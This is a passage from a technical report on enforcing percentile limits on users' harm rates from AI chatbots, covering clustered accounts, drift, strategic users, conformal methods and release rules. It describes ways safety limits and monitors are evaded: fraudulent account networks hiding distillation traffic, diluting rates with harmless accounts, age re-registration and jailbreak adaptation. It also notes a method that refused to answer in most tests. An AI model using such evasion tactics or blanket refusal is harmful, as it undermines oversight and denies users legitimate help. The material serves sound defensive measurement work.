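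Rahman, Rahman and colleagues (2026) noted a similar problem in *Beyond Aggregate Risk*, a study of AI agents that use tools. They set error limits for each kind of field in a tool call, such as an email's recipient or its text. One task may contain several fields of the same kind, so the number of fields may overstate the amount of independent data. Using one field per task would be more cautious, but they did not do so for their main results. In the example above, using one account per group would leave 200 independent accounts instead of the equivalent of 637.

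### Resampling whole groups

If the developer knows which group each user belongs to, it can keep the same regression and change how it measures uncertainty. Parente and Santos Silva (2016) showed in *Quantile Regression with Clustered Data* that the estimated coefficients approach the true ones as the number of independent groups grows, even when members of a group resemble one another.

The most direct way to measure uncertainty is to draw whole groups at random, with replacement, until there are as many as in the original data. The developer refits the regression and repeats the process many times, and the spread of the results gives the standard error. At LinkedIn, where each group was one member's page loads, this resampling took days, so Liu and colleagues derived a formula based on how much the share of slow page loads varies between members. The formula was more than 500 times as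 fast and nearly always agreed with resampling. *Applying the Delta method in metric analytics* (2018) describes a similar approach.

*Cluster-Robust Bootstrap Inference in Quantile Regression Models* (Hagemann, 2014) develops a version of the bootstrap for regression that keeps every group in every round. Each round multiplies each group's contribution to the slope of the pinball loss by a random number drawn for that group, and refits the model with one artificial observation added. In simulations, a test that should have raised a false alarm 5% of the time did so 6.8% of the time with 20 groups and 5.4% with 100. Methods that ignored the groups raised far too many false alarms.

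Those simulations tested the median. Hagemann also examined other percentiles, but only up to the 90th. Most groups may contain nobody above the 99th percentile, so the method would probably need many more groups there. The method also assumes that groups are independent and that each is small compared with the number of groups.

None of this works if the developer doesn't know which accounts belong together. Resampling accounts individually breaks up the groups and repeats the mistake of treating accounts as independent. In the example with groups of 50, a supposed 95% confidence interval would contain the true figure only about 38% of the time. Parente and Santos Silva also provide a test for correlation within groups, but the developer needs to know the groups to use it.

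Knowing only some of the links between accounts still helps. If the developer could link accounts into groups of 25, each half of a true group, the supposed 95% interval would contain the true figure about 84% of the time.

### Split accounts and diluted rates

Hidden groups of accounts can be large. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes campaigns in which three Chinese AI companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges to train their models on Claude's outputs. One network ran over 20,000 accounts at once and mixed their traffic with unrelated customers' requests to avoid detection. When Anthropic banned an account, a new one replaced it.

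Copying a model's abilities isn't harmful output in the sense used here, but people seeking harmful output could use the same methods. In a group of a million accounts, 24,000 would be 2.4%. If all of them had harm rates above the limit, the 99th percentile would be above it too, even though only a few organisations were responsible.

Extra accounts can also lower the percentile. Suppose that 150 of a group's 10,000 users (1.5%) have harm rates above the limit, so the group fails. If someone adds 6,000 automated accounts that only ask for translations, the share falls to 0.94% and the group passes, although the same 150 users are still above the limit.

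Anthropic traced the campaigns through IP addresses, payment methods, synchronised timing and other account data. A developer could use such evidence to combine linked accounts before calculating harm rates. It would have to be careful with IP addresses, since people in the same household or office often share one.

Even with one account per person, a user's harm rate depends on how many harmless conversations they have. Someone with 20 harmful conversations out of 100 has a rate of 20%. If they had another 900 harmless conversations, the rate would fall to 2%, although the harm would be the same. A developer could therefore meet a limit by adding a feature that prompts people to have more harmless conversations.

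Calculating rates separately for each prompt category prevents some of this dilution, because conversations about programming no longer affect the rate for self-harm. Rahman and colleagues found that separate limits for different fields had the same advantage. Fields that determine where an action goes, such as an email's recipient, made up about 12% of their data, so a 1% limit on errors across all fields could allow errors in about 8% of these. In one test with a 10% overall limit, the overall error rate was 2.9%, but the system accepted every such field that an attacker had altered. Users could still lower their rate in a category by asking harmless questions in that category.

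Another option is to limit the number of harmful conversations per user per month. A count fits better with the idea that harm to one person builds up, and harmless conversations can't lower it. But the count would rise if people used the model more, even if the model were no more likely to respond harmfully. A developer could set limits on both the rate and the count, or use quantile regression to estimate the 99th percentile of the count for each level of use.

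### What public logs allow

Some public datasets link conversations to users, at least roughly. Yan and colleagues list 210,479 users for the million conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M, an average of fewer than five each. WildChat, the dataset that Williams and colleagues used for their public forecasts, labels each conversation with a scrambled version of the user's IP address. *WildVis* (2024), a free tool, lets researchers filter conversations by this code.

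A researcher could therefore group WildChat's conversations by IP address, have a current model write new replies, and grade those replies to estimate a harm rate for each address. But an address is a poor substitute for a person, because someone who changes networks can appear as several users and people who share a network can appear as one. Merging people averages their rates, which can hide a person with a high rate.

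Hicke and Tomlinson tried to remove shared networks from a version of WildChat with 4.8 million conversations. They excluded addresses linked to more than three countries, states or languages, and addresses with more than 161 conversations. This removed only 3,099 addresses but 677,000 conversations, about a fifth of those they could link to an address. That left 2.5 million conversations from 1.8 million addresses, an average of 1.4 each. The filter was reasonable for their purposes, but in a study of harm rates it would remove the genuine heavy users, whose rates are the easiest to measure. By comparison, the observed rate for someone with one conversation can only be 0% or 100%.

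WildChat's users are also unusual. Its chatbots were on Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models and datasets. Even among light users, programming made up 14.5% of conversations in WildChat, compared with 5.1% in Copilot, and creative writing made up 21.6%, compared with 3.5%. In both topics and tasks, WildChat's users were most like Copilot's heavy users. Later parts of the WildChat data contain large bursts of near-identical automated prompts, so Hicke and Tomlinson used only conversations from before September 2024 in their main analysis.

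WildChat records country and language, but *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) notes that its users are anonymous and their demographic make-up is unclear. A researcher could therefore fit percentiles by topic and language, but not by age. The study would usefully test the methods for handling noise and groups, but its percentiles would not apply to a typical chatbot's users.

Companies have better records, but these have their own privacy limits. Hicke and Tomlinson identified Copilot users by logins and cookies, but reported only figures that each combined data from more than 200 people. To apply that rule to the users above a 99th percentile, a developer would need data on more than 20,000 users in each group.

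## Whether the percentile holds after release

Even with complete records of past users, a developer that relies on a fitted percentile has to assume that future users will resemble them. If F(r | x) is the share of users with features x whose harm rate is r or less, the assumption is

F_after(r | x) = F_before(r | x)

for every combination of prompt category and user context. Conformal calibration, which corrects a fitted percentile with held-out users, assumes more. It also needs the mix of features to stay the same.

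### A changed mix and changed behaviour

Suppose that 20% of the teenagers on a service are heavy users and that 3% of these have harm rates above the limit, compared with 0.4% of light users. The share of all teenagers above the limit is then 0.2 × 3% + 0.8 × 0.4% = 0.92%, so the group's 99th percentile is within the limit. If heavy users grow to 40% of the group after release, the share above the limit rises to 1.44% and the 99th percentile exceeds the limit, even though the percentages for heavy and light users are the same as before.

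The developer can predict this from old data if it knows the new mix. It counts each heavy user in the old sample 40/20 = 2 times and each light user 60/80 = 0.75 times, which gives 1.44%. Weighting makes the estimate less precise, because the weighted sample carries about as much information as an unweighted one 80% of its size. Reweighting can't account for kinds of users missing from the old data, such as the first users in a new country.

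Suppose instead that the mix stays the same but 6% of heavy users have rates above the limit, perhaps because they have started using the model differently. The true share of users above the limit is then 1.52%, but the reweighted estimate is still 0.92% because all the weights equal one.

*Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (Hu and Su, 2026) demonstrated this second kind of change with multiple-choice questions. Hu and Su calibrated four small open models to produce sets of answers that would include the right one 90% of the time. When they then showed the models an invented conversation in which other models all gave the same wrong answer, the sets included the right answer only 74% of the time. Reweighting by question had no effect because the questions were unchanged.

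Coverage can fall much more on some questions than it does overall. When Hu and Su combined the four models into one system and put every question under this pressure, overall coverage was 76%, but coverage on a band of questions the system had been unsure about fell from 87% to 47%. When an attacker targeted only the tenth of questions with the least confident answers, coverage fell from 92% to 52% on those questions and from 90% to 86% overall.

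Recalibrating on answers given under pressure restored 90% coverage, but the average set of remaining options grew from 2.4 to 3.1 out of four. A system that acts only when a single option remains could then act on 3.6% of questions, down from 44.6% before the attack. The defender would also need to know which questions were under attack. The experiment concerns quiz answers, not harm, but a jailbreak pasted in front of a request is similar because it changes the model's behaviour without changing the user's age band or the topic.

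Reweighting can also fail in practice when only the mix has changed. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) tested it on four classifiers that flag harmful prompts. The weights came from a regression trained to tell old prompts from new ones by their embeddings, the long lists of numbers a model uses to represent text. For three of the four classifiers, the regression separated old from new perfectly, so every old prompt got the same minimum weight and the correction had no effect. Compressing each embedding to 32 numbers helped on the one type of change for which Leong tested this fix. A developer that reweights by a few features, such as age band and language, is less likely to have this problem.

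### Drift in OpenAI's traffic

The best public figures on drift come from the deployment simulation by Williams and colleagues, who tracked weekly rates of misbehaviour in ChatGPT. For the median category, the rate varied more from week to week under one model than between models, but above the 75th percentile of categories, it varied more between models. Hateful replies, for example, went from 11.4 per 100,000 under GPT-5 to 38.0 under GPT-5.1, 17.8 under GPT-5.2 and 39.0 under GPT-5.4.

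A service could therefore meet a limit in one week and break it in another without any new release. OpenAI also changed its system prompts and made other adjustments during these periods, so users may not be the cause. Williams and colleagues sampled from long periods to get broad coverage, but now suspect the most recent traffic would have given better forecasts.

They isolated the effect of changed traffic by comparing GPT-5.4's simulated replies in conversations from GPT-5.2's deployment with those in conversations from GPT-5.4's own deployment. In the worst forecasts, the change in traffic mattered much less than the flaws in the simulated environment described earlier, and alone it would have caused an error of at most about a factor of 2.5.

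That is reassuring about traffic over a few months, though a factor of 2.5 would still turn a forecast of 0.5% into 1.25%. Reweighting corrects for changed traffic, so it would not have reduced the larger source of error. Williams and colleagues warn that the rates may not be as stable when a model gains major new abilities or tools. Their rates are also per 100,000 replies, so we can't tell from them whether the distribution across users was stable.

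### When a few users adapt

The harm rates of a small group of users can change a lot while the average stays fairly steady, and a percentile can also miss this change. For example, the invented model A gives every user a harm rate of 0.1%. Some users then learn an input, perhaps from a website, that raises their rate to 20%.

| Share of users who adapt | Mean rate | 99th percentile | Expected shortfall at 99% |
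|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 0.12% | 0.1% | 2.1% |
| 0.5% | 0.20% | 0.1% | 10.1% |
| 1% | 0.30% | 0.1% | 20% |
| 2% | 0.50% | 20% | 20% |

When 0.5% of users have adapted, the mean has doubled but the 99th percentile is still 0.1%. It jumps to 20% once just over 1% of users have adapted. With a million users, 10,000 could adapt without breaking a 1% limit on the 99th percentile. About 5,000 adapted users would break a 0.2% limit on the mean, and about 450 would break a 1% limit on expected shortfall.

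For monitoring, a developer would do better to track the share of users whose harm rate is above a fixed limit. The 99th percentile exceeds the limit exactly when this share exceeds 1%, but the share rises gradually, so the developer can see the problem growing before then. Suppose each user has 100 conversations a month and the developer counts users with at least five harmful ones. It would expect to find none among a million users of the original model A. If 500 users adapt, nearly all of them will be counted, while the mean harm rate will rise only from 0.10% to 0.11%, which ordinary weekly drift could easily hide. If the number of adapted users doubled every week, the 99th percentile would jump about a month later.

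### Users who change their features

Users can also change the features by which the developer groups them. In 2016, the computer scientist Moritz Hardt and three colleagues studied this kind of behaviour under the name strategic classification. An institution announces a rule for classifying people, and each person then decides whether to alter their features to get a better result. The standard example is a bank whose loan applicants adjust whatever its credit model rewards. Someone with features x chooses the new features x′ that maximise

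u(x′, θ) − c(x′, x)

where θ stands for the rule, u is the benefit of appearing as x′ and c is the cost of the change. The cheaper a feature is to change, the further people will move it.

Users can easily change their stated age. Suppose a service has 900,000 adults, all with harm rates of 0.1%, and 100,000 teenagers, of whom 8,000 have a rate of 5% and the rest 0.1%. Each group's 99th percentile harm rate is limited to 1%, so the teenage group fails and the developer announces restrictions for teenagers. Before the restrictions take effect, 7,500 of the 8,000 re-register as adults. They now make up 0.83% of the adult group, and the 500 who remain make up 0.54% of the teenage group. When the developer measures again, both groups pass, although the same 8,000 people still have a rate of 5%.

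Reweighting wouldn't reveal this, because users labelled "adult" now behave differently than before. Features that are hard to fake, such as a verified age or a long payment history, are safer for setting limits, but collecting them reduces users' privacy.

### When repeated refitting settles

Refitting the percentile on new data whenever users change produces new limits, which may change users' behaviour again. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) analyses this loop in general, with strategic classification as a special case. Its opening example is a bank that predicts a high risk of default, charges a high interest rate because of it, and so makes default more likely.

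Let D(θ) be the population that results from deploying a model with parameters θ. Each refit chooses the parameters with the lowest average loss on the population that the last ones produced:

θₜ₊₁ = the θ that minimises the average loss over D(θₜ)

The process settles if it reaches a stable point, where refitting no longer changes the parameters. Perdomo and colleagues proved that it will do so under three conditions. The loss must be smooth, meaning that its slope changes at a rate of at most β. It must also be strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards everywhere by at least some amount γ. Finally, the population must react weakly enough that its sensitivity ε is below γ/β. Each refit then multiplies the distance to the stable point by at most εβ/γ. If that factor is a half, ten refits shrink the distance about a thousandfold.

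The guarantee no longer holds if any one of the conditions fails. In the simplest counterexample in "Performative Prediction", the outcome is 0 when the prediction is at least a half and 1 when it is lower, so refitting makes the prediction alternate between 0 and 1 forever. "Performative Prediction" also simulates a credit scorer on data about 18,357 people, who could alter three of their ten features. Refitting settled within a few rounds when people reacted weakly and never settled when they reacted strongly.

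Deployment limits could produce a similar cycle. Suppose the 99th percentile of a group's harm rates is 3% without an extra safety filter and 0.5% with it, and the limit is 1%. If the developer refits every month and uses the filter only when the latest percentile exceeds the limit, it will switch the filter on and off indefinitely, exposing users to the higher rate every other month. Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami (2024), in *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction*, found that the process settles in a broader class of problems when each refit also uses data from earlier rounds. In this example, the developer would see by comparing earlier months that the low percentile depends on the filter.

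The theorem doesn't cover quantile regression, because the pinball loss is two straight lines that meet at a corner, which makes it neither smooth nor strongly convex. Refitting may still converge, because averaging over many users rounds off the corner. But the curvature of the average loss equals the density of users at the percentile, which is usually low in the tail. So a small change in the population can move a 99th percentile a long way, and the refitted estimate will move with it.

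If the process settles, the percentile is accurate for the population that the developer's limits have produced, but it may still be a high harm rate.

*Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (Mahrous and Di Pietro, 2026) works out what conformal calibration can guarantee at a stable point. It measures the population's reaction by L, which bounds how much the probability of any event can change per unit of change in the predictor. If L is 1 or more, no method can guarantee coverage for every such population from a finite sample without sometimes giving a useless prediction, such as a harm rate of up to 100%. If L is below 1, a guarantee is possible, but the amount of data needed grows in proportion to 1/(1 − L)², so it is four times as much at L = 0.5 as at L = 0, about eleven times at 0.7 and a hundred times at 0.9.

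In the paper's lending example, L is the effect of a loan on repayment multiplied by the density of applicants around the bank's cut-off. By analogy, L would be high if restrictions changed users' behaviour a lot and many users were close to triggering them. Nobody appears to have estimated L for chatbot users, so a developer can't yet tell whether it is high for its own users.

One of their results can be used without L. If no event's probability differs by more than d between the calibration population and the later one, coverage falls by at most d. For example, if 0.5% of model A's users adapt, a figure calibrated to cover 99% of users still covers at least 98.5%. The guarantee doesn't limit how high the remaining users' harm rates can be.

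### Adjusting the forecast after every user

*Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (Gibbs and Candès, 2021) presents a method that makes no assumption about how the data change. Applied to harm rates, the method would forecast an upper bound for each user in turn and adjust itself after each result.

Suppose that 1% of users should exceed their forecasts. The method keeps a working level αₜ, starting at 0.01, and uses the 1 − αₜ quantile of past rates as the forecast for user t. The error errₜ is 1 if the user's rate exceeds the forecast and 0 if it doesn't. The level then changes to

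αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(0.01 − errₜ)

where γ now stands for the step size. A miss lowers the level by 0.99γ, which raises the next forecast, and a hit raises the level by 0.01γ. If αₜ falls below zero, the forecast becomes unlimited, which for a harm rate means 100%.

Adding up the changes over T users gives

Σ (errₜ − 0.01) = (α₁ − αₜ₌ₜₒₜₐₗ₊₁)/γ

where the last level is the one after all T users. The levels can't leave the range from −γ to 1 + γ, so the average miss rate differs from 1% by at most (1 + γ)/(γT). With γ = 0.005, that is two percentage points after 10,000 users and 0.2 after 100,000. This holds even if users are actively trying to break the forecasts.

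The guarantee covers only the long-run average, so all the misses could fall in the same week or on the same group of users. It also allows useless forecasts. With γ = 0.005, three misses in a row push the level below zero, and the method then forecasts 100% for nearly a hundred users before it recovers. With a step fifty times smaller, it takes about a hundred misses in a row to push the level below zero, but the average miss rate needs fifty times as many users to come equally close to 1%.

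The method forecasts harm rates but does not reduce them. If a jailbreak raises many users' rates to 20%, the forecast will rise to 20% and be correct. To enforce a deployment limit, the developer has to restrict the model when the forecast exceeds that limit. Feedback would also be slow, since a user's monthly harm rate is known only at the end of the month.

Gibbs and Candès had a result for shorter stretches, but it assumed that the size of the shift was known in advance, that the data followed a particular statistical model and that the regression was never refitted. Their follow-up, *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022), removes these assumptions with a method that adapts as the size of the shift changes. The method's bounds on coverage over a given stretch still depend on how much the data shift during that stretch.

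### A limit that holds at every moment

A guarantee that holds only on average is too weak when early failures can't be undone. Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Conformal Selective Acting*, imagine a hospital whose contract requires that, at any time, at most 5% of its chatbot's released answers fail an automatic check. Their method withholds an answer when the model's confidence in it is below a threshold. To choose the threshold, it in effect places a running bet on each possible value being safe.

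Each bet starts with a stake of 1. A correct released answer multiplies the stake by 1 + λα and a wrong one multiplies it by 1 − λ(1 − α), where α is the permitted error rate and λ the size of the bet. If the threshold is unsafe, the stake has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, however long the bet runs. A threshold whose stake reaches 20 therefore counts as safe with 95% confidence. (With several thresholds, the required stake is higher.)

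The same bet could test whether more than 1% of users exceed a limit on harm rates, by treating each such user as an error. With the largest possible bet, the stake reaches 20 after 299 consecutive users within the limit, as many as a single test on a random sample needs. But one user above the limit would permanently reduce the stake to zero. Khosravi and Huo cap the bet at half that size, so a user above the limit at most halves the stake, but reaching 20 takes at least 595 users.

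The 16 tests used medical exam questions and school mathematics problems, ordered to be as difficult as possible for the method and its rivals. Each test was run ten times.

| Method | Tests with a broken limit | Tests with no answers released | Average error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conformal selective acting | 0 of 16 | 9 of 16 | 3.2% |
| Fixed threshold from conformal risk control | 4 of 16 | 9 of 16 | 4.2% |
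| Adaptive conformal inference | 15 of 16 | 0 of 16 | 13.7% |
| Releasing every answer | 16 of 16 | 0 of 16 | 25.3% |

Adaptive conformal inference broke the limit in almost every test, which is unsurprising because it doesn't guarantee that the limit is met at every moment. The new method never broke the limit, but in more than half of the tests this was because it never answered. These results contradict the paper's abstract, which claims that the method avoids such refusals in every test. Not answering may be better than giving a wrong dose in a hospital, but refusing every user of a general chatbot would amount to withdrawing the model.

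These tests concern wrong answers, not harmful ones, and they rely on an automatic check that makes no mistakes. Khosravi and Huo leave imperfect graders, such as other language models, to later work.

### Forecasts when few labels are available

*Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (Skalse, Pona and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that does concern harm, although it tests a filter for users' prompts, not a model's replies. The filter sorts prompts into 14 classes, one for safe prompts and 13 for different risks, and outputs a set of classes that should include the right one. In each round, the paper's method either makes a prediction or obtains the correct label, but never both. This resembles a service that can afford to have people check only a small share of its traffic.

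The team trained the filter on plainly worded prompts and tested it on 6,404 that had been rewritten to evade safeguards. The accuracy of its single best guess fell from 79% on plain prompts to 59% on rewritten ones. The method could keep coverage up only by listing more classes. In one setting, it listed an average of three classes per rewritten prompt, and the correct class was among them 72% of the time. If the list includes both "safe" and several risks, the service can't use it to decide whether to block the prompt.

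Adaptive conformal inference achieved the same coverage with somewhat smaller sets, but it was given the correct label after every prediction, while the new method used only about 5% of the labels. A developer that can't grade every conversation may prefer the new method despite its larger sets.

The formal guarantee is much too loose for a 99th percentile. With 32 possible thresholds, coverage could fall short of the chosen level by up to 4.7/∛T on average, where T is the number of rounds. That is 25 percentage points for 6,404 prompts, and reducing it to one point would take about 105 million rounds. The guarantee allows hostile prompts but assumes they are fixed in advance, so it doesn't cover users who adapt to refusals.

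### Detecting a change

A developer could wait for an alarm instead of adjusting continuously. Leong's monitor compares a classifier's most recent 100 or 200 scores with the same number from the start of the stream. For every possible score, it calculates the share of prompts in each set at or below that score. It raises an alarm if the largest gap between the two shares exceeds a threshold set using streams with no change.

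Across 800 runs with four classifiers and five types of change, the monitor detected 86.8% of the changes without a false alarm on a matching unchanged stream. With windows of 100 scores, detection took about 40 prompts on average. These tests do concern harm, but each stream changed drastically, from 500 harmless prompts to 300 that came mostly from harmful sources. In a real service, harmful requests would be mixed into ordinary traffic. In a separate test on more varied traffic, false alarms were 5.4 times as common until Leong recalibrated the threshold.

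A monitor of this kind would miss the adaptation in model A. If it compared users' harm rates and 0.5% of users adapted, the largest gap between the two sets' distributions would be about half a percentage point. With 100 users in each set, chance produces gaps of 19 points or more about 5% of the time. The developer would need roughly 150,000 users in each set to distinguish a half-point gap from chance. Counting users with at least five harmful conversations out of 100 is far more sensitive, because a random sample of 1,000 users would have a 99% chance of including at least one who had adapted. In a real service some users would already have high rates, so the developer would have to compare the count with its usual level, which would take a larger sample.

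## Choosing the percentile and the limit

The earlier examples used the 99th percentile and a limit of 1% for illustration. A developer applying such a rule has to choose and defend both numbers and the groups they apply to. Companies' current rules offer little guidance, because most concern what a model can do rather than how often it does harm.

### How companies set limits now

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) distinguishes capability thresholds, which depend on what a model can do, from risk thresholds, which depend on the likelihood and severity of the harm it could cause. A limit on users' harm rates is closer to a risk threshold, though it counts harmful replies rather than measuring the damage they do. In 2024, AI companies had begun to adopt capability thresholds but did not appear to have clear risk thresholds.

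When Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) reviewed companies' thresholds for cyberattacks in January 2026, in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, the thresholds were still based mainly on what models could do. A model reached OpenAI's "High" level if, for example, it could automate whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. The coding company Magic had an unusually specific threshold for models that make it at least ten times cheaper for an expert attacker to find new vulnerabilities. Meta started from outcomes, such as large-scale fraud, and worked back to the capabilities they would require. Companies often revise the documents that set these thresholds, so some of the wording may have changed since.

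Capability thresholds make sense for catastrophic misuse, which is too rare to measure in ordinary traffic. They are less useful for harms such as bad advice on self-harm, which don't require a very capable model. OpenAI's unpublished safety bar for sexual content comes closest to a limit on a measured rate.

In the European Union, makers of the most advanced AI models can follow a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of that code, a company divides each large-scale risk into measurable tiers, including at least one that its model hasn't reached. It must define the tiers by capabilities, but may add other measures, such as estimates of risk or of how the model tends to behave. A percentile of users' harm rates could therefore supplement a capability tier, but could replace one only if the risk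 is outside a specified list and such tiers don't suit it.

The company must also leave a safety margin to allow for improvements in the model after testing, tests that don't bring out its full abilities, and safeguards that people get around. The margin should also take account of how accurate similar assessments have been. OpenAI's forecasts of mean harm rates had a median error of a factor of 1.5, so a margin of that size would cover only about half of them. The code requires the margin to be appropriate but gives no figure. If the risk isn't acceptable, the company must withhold, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add safeguards and assess the risk again.

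Jackson and colleagues want numerical thresholds. They criticise companies' thresholds as weakly linked to evidence and governments' thresholds as vague. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) add in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that new safety practices for advanced AI often don't fit established risk management and may undermine it.

Koessler and colleagues prefer risk thresholds in principle, but consider estimates of AI risk too unreliable to be the only basis for a release decision. They recommend using risk thresholds mainly to help set capability thresholds. They are concerned with dangers such as biological weapons, where companies have few past cases to learn from. A developer can measure much more directly how often its model breaks a harassment policy, so a numerical limit is more practical for harassment.

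### From an estimate to a decision

A developer could turn the percentile into a release decision in five steps:

1. Before seeing any results, write down the harm, the grader, the period, the groups, the percentile, the limit, the confidence level, the sample size and the grounds for excluding an account.
2. Sample users at random from each group and estimate the percentile for each prompt category. Before release, this means having the new model write replies in past conversations, as in OpenAI's simulation, but keeping each user's conversations together.
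3. Calculate an upper confidence bound for each percentile.
4. Compare each bound with the limit.
5. Release the model if every bound is within the limit. If a few combinations of category and group fail, restrict the model there, for instance by keeping the old model for teenagers' conversations about self-harm. If many fail, or the developer can't isolate the ones that do, hold the model back.

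The third step can reverse the decision. Suppose the limit on the 99th percentile is a harm rate of 1%, and 15 of 2,000 sampled teenagers (0.75%) are above it. The estimated percentile is then within the limit. But if slightly more than 1% of all teenagers were above the limit, a sample of 2,000 would still contain 15 or fewer of them about 16% of the time. To be 95% confident that the true percentile is within the limit, the developer can accept at most 12 teenagers above it in the sample.

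The estimate is the 21st-highest rate in the sample, and the upper bound is the 13th-highest. If 15 teenagers have rates above the limit, the estimate passes and the upper bound fails. The table gives the chance of passing each test, assuming that users are independent and the developer knows their underlying rates.

| True share of users above the limit | Chance of passing on the estimate | Chance of passing on the bound |
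|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | over 99.9% | 99% |
| 0.5% | 99.8% | 79% |
| 0.75% | 92% | 27% |
| Just over 1% | 56% | 4% |

A developer that relied on the estimate would release the model to a group just over the limit more than half the time. Relying on the bound prevents this, but the developer would also withhold the model from many groups that are within the limit.

When a group passes on the estimate but fails on the bound, the developer can sample more people, but it has to plan for this in advance. If it kept drawing fresh samples of 2,000 until one passed, a group just over the limit would have about an 18% chance of passing within five attempts.

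### What determines the percentile

On a service with a million users, a limit on the 90th percentile allows up to 100,000 people to have harm rates above the limit. Setting it on the 99th percentile allows up to 10,000, and on the 99.99th up to 100. Whether 10,000 is too many depends on the harm. If everyone has 100 conversations a month, a 1% limit on the 99th percentile allows up to 10,000 people to have more than one harmful conversation a month. That might be acceptable if the replies were mildly offensive, but not if they encouraged suicide.

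Regulators in other industries set very low limits for severe harms. Koessler and colleagues cite US aviation guidance that a failure preventing safe flight and landing should have a probability of at most one in a billion per flight hour. In the UK nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public above one in 10,000 per plant per year is unacceptable, and a risk below one in a million is broadly acceptable. A developer could similarly use two limits, holding a model back above the higher one and releasing it below the lower one. Between the two, it would have to make every reasonably practical improvement before release.

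Those limits apply to the probability of an event, and a percentile of users is a poor substitute for that probability when the harm is that severe. A developer would do better to limit the total number of incidents, or to rely on adversarial testing if the harm comes from deliberate misuse.

The available data also restrict the choice of percentile, because allowing a tenth as many users above the limit requires a sample about ten times as large. Confirming with 95% confidence that no more than ten users in a million exceed a limit would require a sample of about 300,000 users with none above it.

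A simple starting limit is the current model's percentile in each group, so that no group's figure gets worse. Using the same grader for both models would also cancel some of the grader's errors. But if the current figure for teenagers is 5%, this rule would accept another model at 5%. An absolute limit avoids this, but someone has to set it by weighing the harm against the model's benefits and the cost of reducing the harm. Koessler and colleagues think regulators are the most legitimate people to make that judgement.

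### The US limit on lead in tap water

American water utilities have worked under a percentile limit for lead since 1991. They test water from customers' taps, concentrating on homes at high risk of lead contamination. If the 90th percentile of the results is above the "action level", which the EPA, the federal environmental regulator, gives as 15 parts per billion (ppb), the utility must take steps such as treating the water to make it less corrosive and warning customers.

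The federal regulation *General requirements and action level*, published in the eCFR, sets out the calculation. The utility sorts its n results from lowest to highest and takes the one in position 0.9n. With 100 samples, this is the 90th, so the lead levels in the ten highest could rise by any amount without changing the result. With five samples, the utility averages the two highest, and with fewer than five it uses the highest. It then compares this estimate with the action level, without a confidence bound.

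In October 2024, the EPA revised its rule to lower the action level from 15 to 10 ppb (EPA, 2024). The revised rule took effect that December, but the 15 ppb level applies until November 1, 2027, the deadline for utilities to comply with most of the rule. *EPA finalizes lead pipe guidance over enviro objections* (Willson, 2026) reports that the Trump administration issued final guidance on identifying and replacing lead pipes in August 2026. A trade association for water utilities has challenged the rule in court, and the administration is defending it. *Groups Head to Court to Defend Lead Pipe Rule* (NRDC, 2026) announced a hearing for September 30, but the court appears not to have ruled by early December.

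The revision also requires almost all utilities to replace their lead pipes, generally within ten years, whatever their 90th percentile. Under the 1991 rule, utilities below 15 ppb didn't have to. NRDC's *American Water Works Association v. EPA (Lead and Copper Rule Improvements)* argues that this exemption left millions of pipes in the ground and exposed more than 20 million people to contaminated water. NRDC, an environmental group, is a party to the case, but a utility that had met the limit did have little legal reason to go further. A developer could likewise commit to fixing known causes of harm even when every group meets the limit.

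### How Flint's result changed

Lead levels rose in Flint, Michigan, after the city began taking its water from the Flint River in 2014. According to Michigan Public's *How dropping two of Flint's lead test numbers changed things* (2015), the city collected 71 samples in 2015, with a 90th percentile above the limit of 15 ppb. State officials told the city to drop two samples for breaking the testing rules. The 90th percentile of the remaining 69 was below 15 ppb, so the city passed. If it had dropped only one of the high samples, the 90th percentile would have been 15.5 ppb and the city would have failed.

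Michigan Public (2015) reported that the dropped samples had 104 and 20 ppb of lead. The state excluded the first because the home had a water filter and the second because it came from a business. But the rule excludes homes with filters because a filter can make the result too low, and the 104 ppb result was the highest in the sample. The state denied altering the test to get under the limit.

With 71 samples, the 90th percentile is at position 0.9 × 71 = 63.9, which rounds to the 64th-lowest result, or the eighth-highest. Dropping two samples leaves 69, and the position becomes 62.1, which rounds to the 62nd-lowest result, again the eighth-highest. But both dropped samples ranked above this result, so it was the tenth-highest of the original 71.

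A confidence bound would have made the result much harder to change. At least six of the 69 samples were above the limit of 15 ppb. If the samples had been random draws from the city's high-risk homes, at most two could have been above it to give 95% confidence that the 90th percentile was within the limit.

However, no bound can correct for testing the wrong homes. Flint later acknowledged in its water quality report for 2015 that some sampling sites did not qualify as high-risk. The EPA Office of Inspector General's *EPA OIG finds management weaknesses delayed response to Flint water crisis* (2018) found that Flint had not kept the inventory of lead pipes it needed to choose sites. The ACLU of Michigan, a civil liberties group, found that only 13 of the 71 homes had been among the 100 tested in 2014, and that the state cut the required number of samples from 100 to 60 after the city had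 fallen short.

Clear rules for excluding samples are hard to write, even after such a failure. The Michigan Department of Environmental Quality's *90th Percentile Lead & Copper Calculation*, which covers Flint's tests in early 2018, says that unclear wording in the rule led to many questions about which samples were valid.

A developer would face similar choices about which accounts to count. Suppose 104 of 10,000 sampled users are above the limit, so the group fails even on the estimate. If the developer excludes five of them as suspected security researchers, 99 of the remaining 9,995 are above the limit, or 0.99%, and the estimate passes. Each exclusion might be justified, but accounts with high harm rates will attract the most suspicion. Whoever decides on exclusions should not know the accounts' harm rates, and the developer should publish the result with and without the excluded accounts.

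### Who chooses the groups

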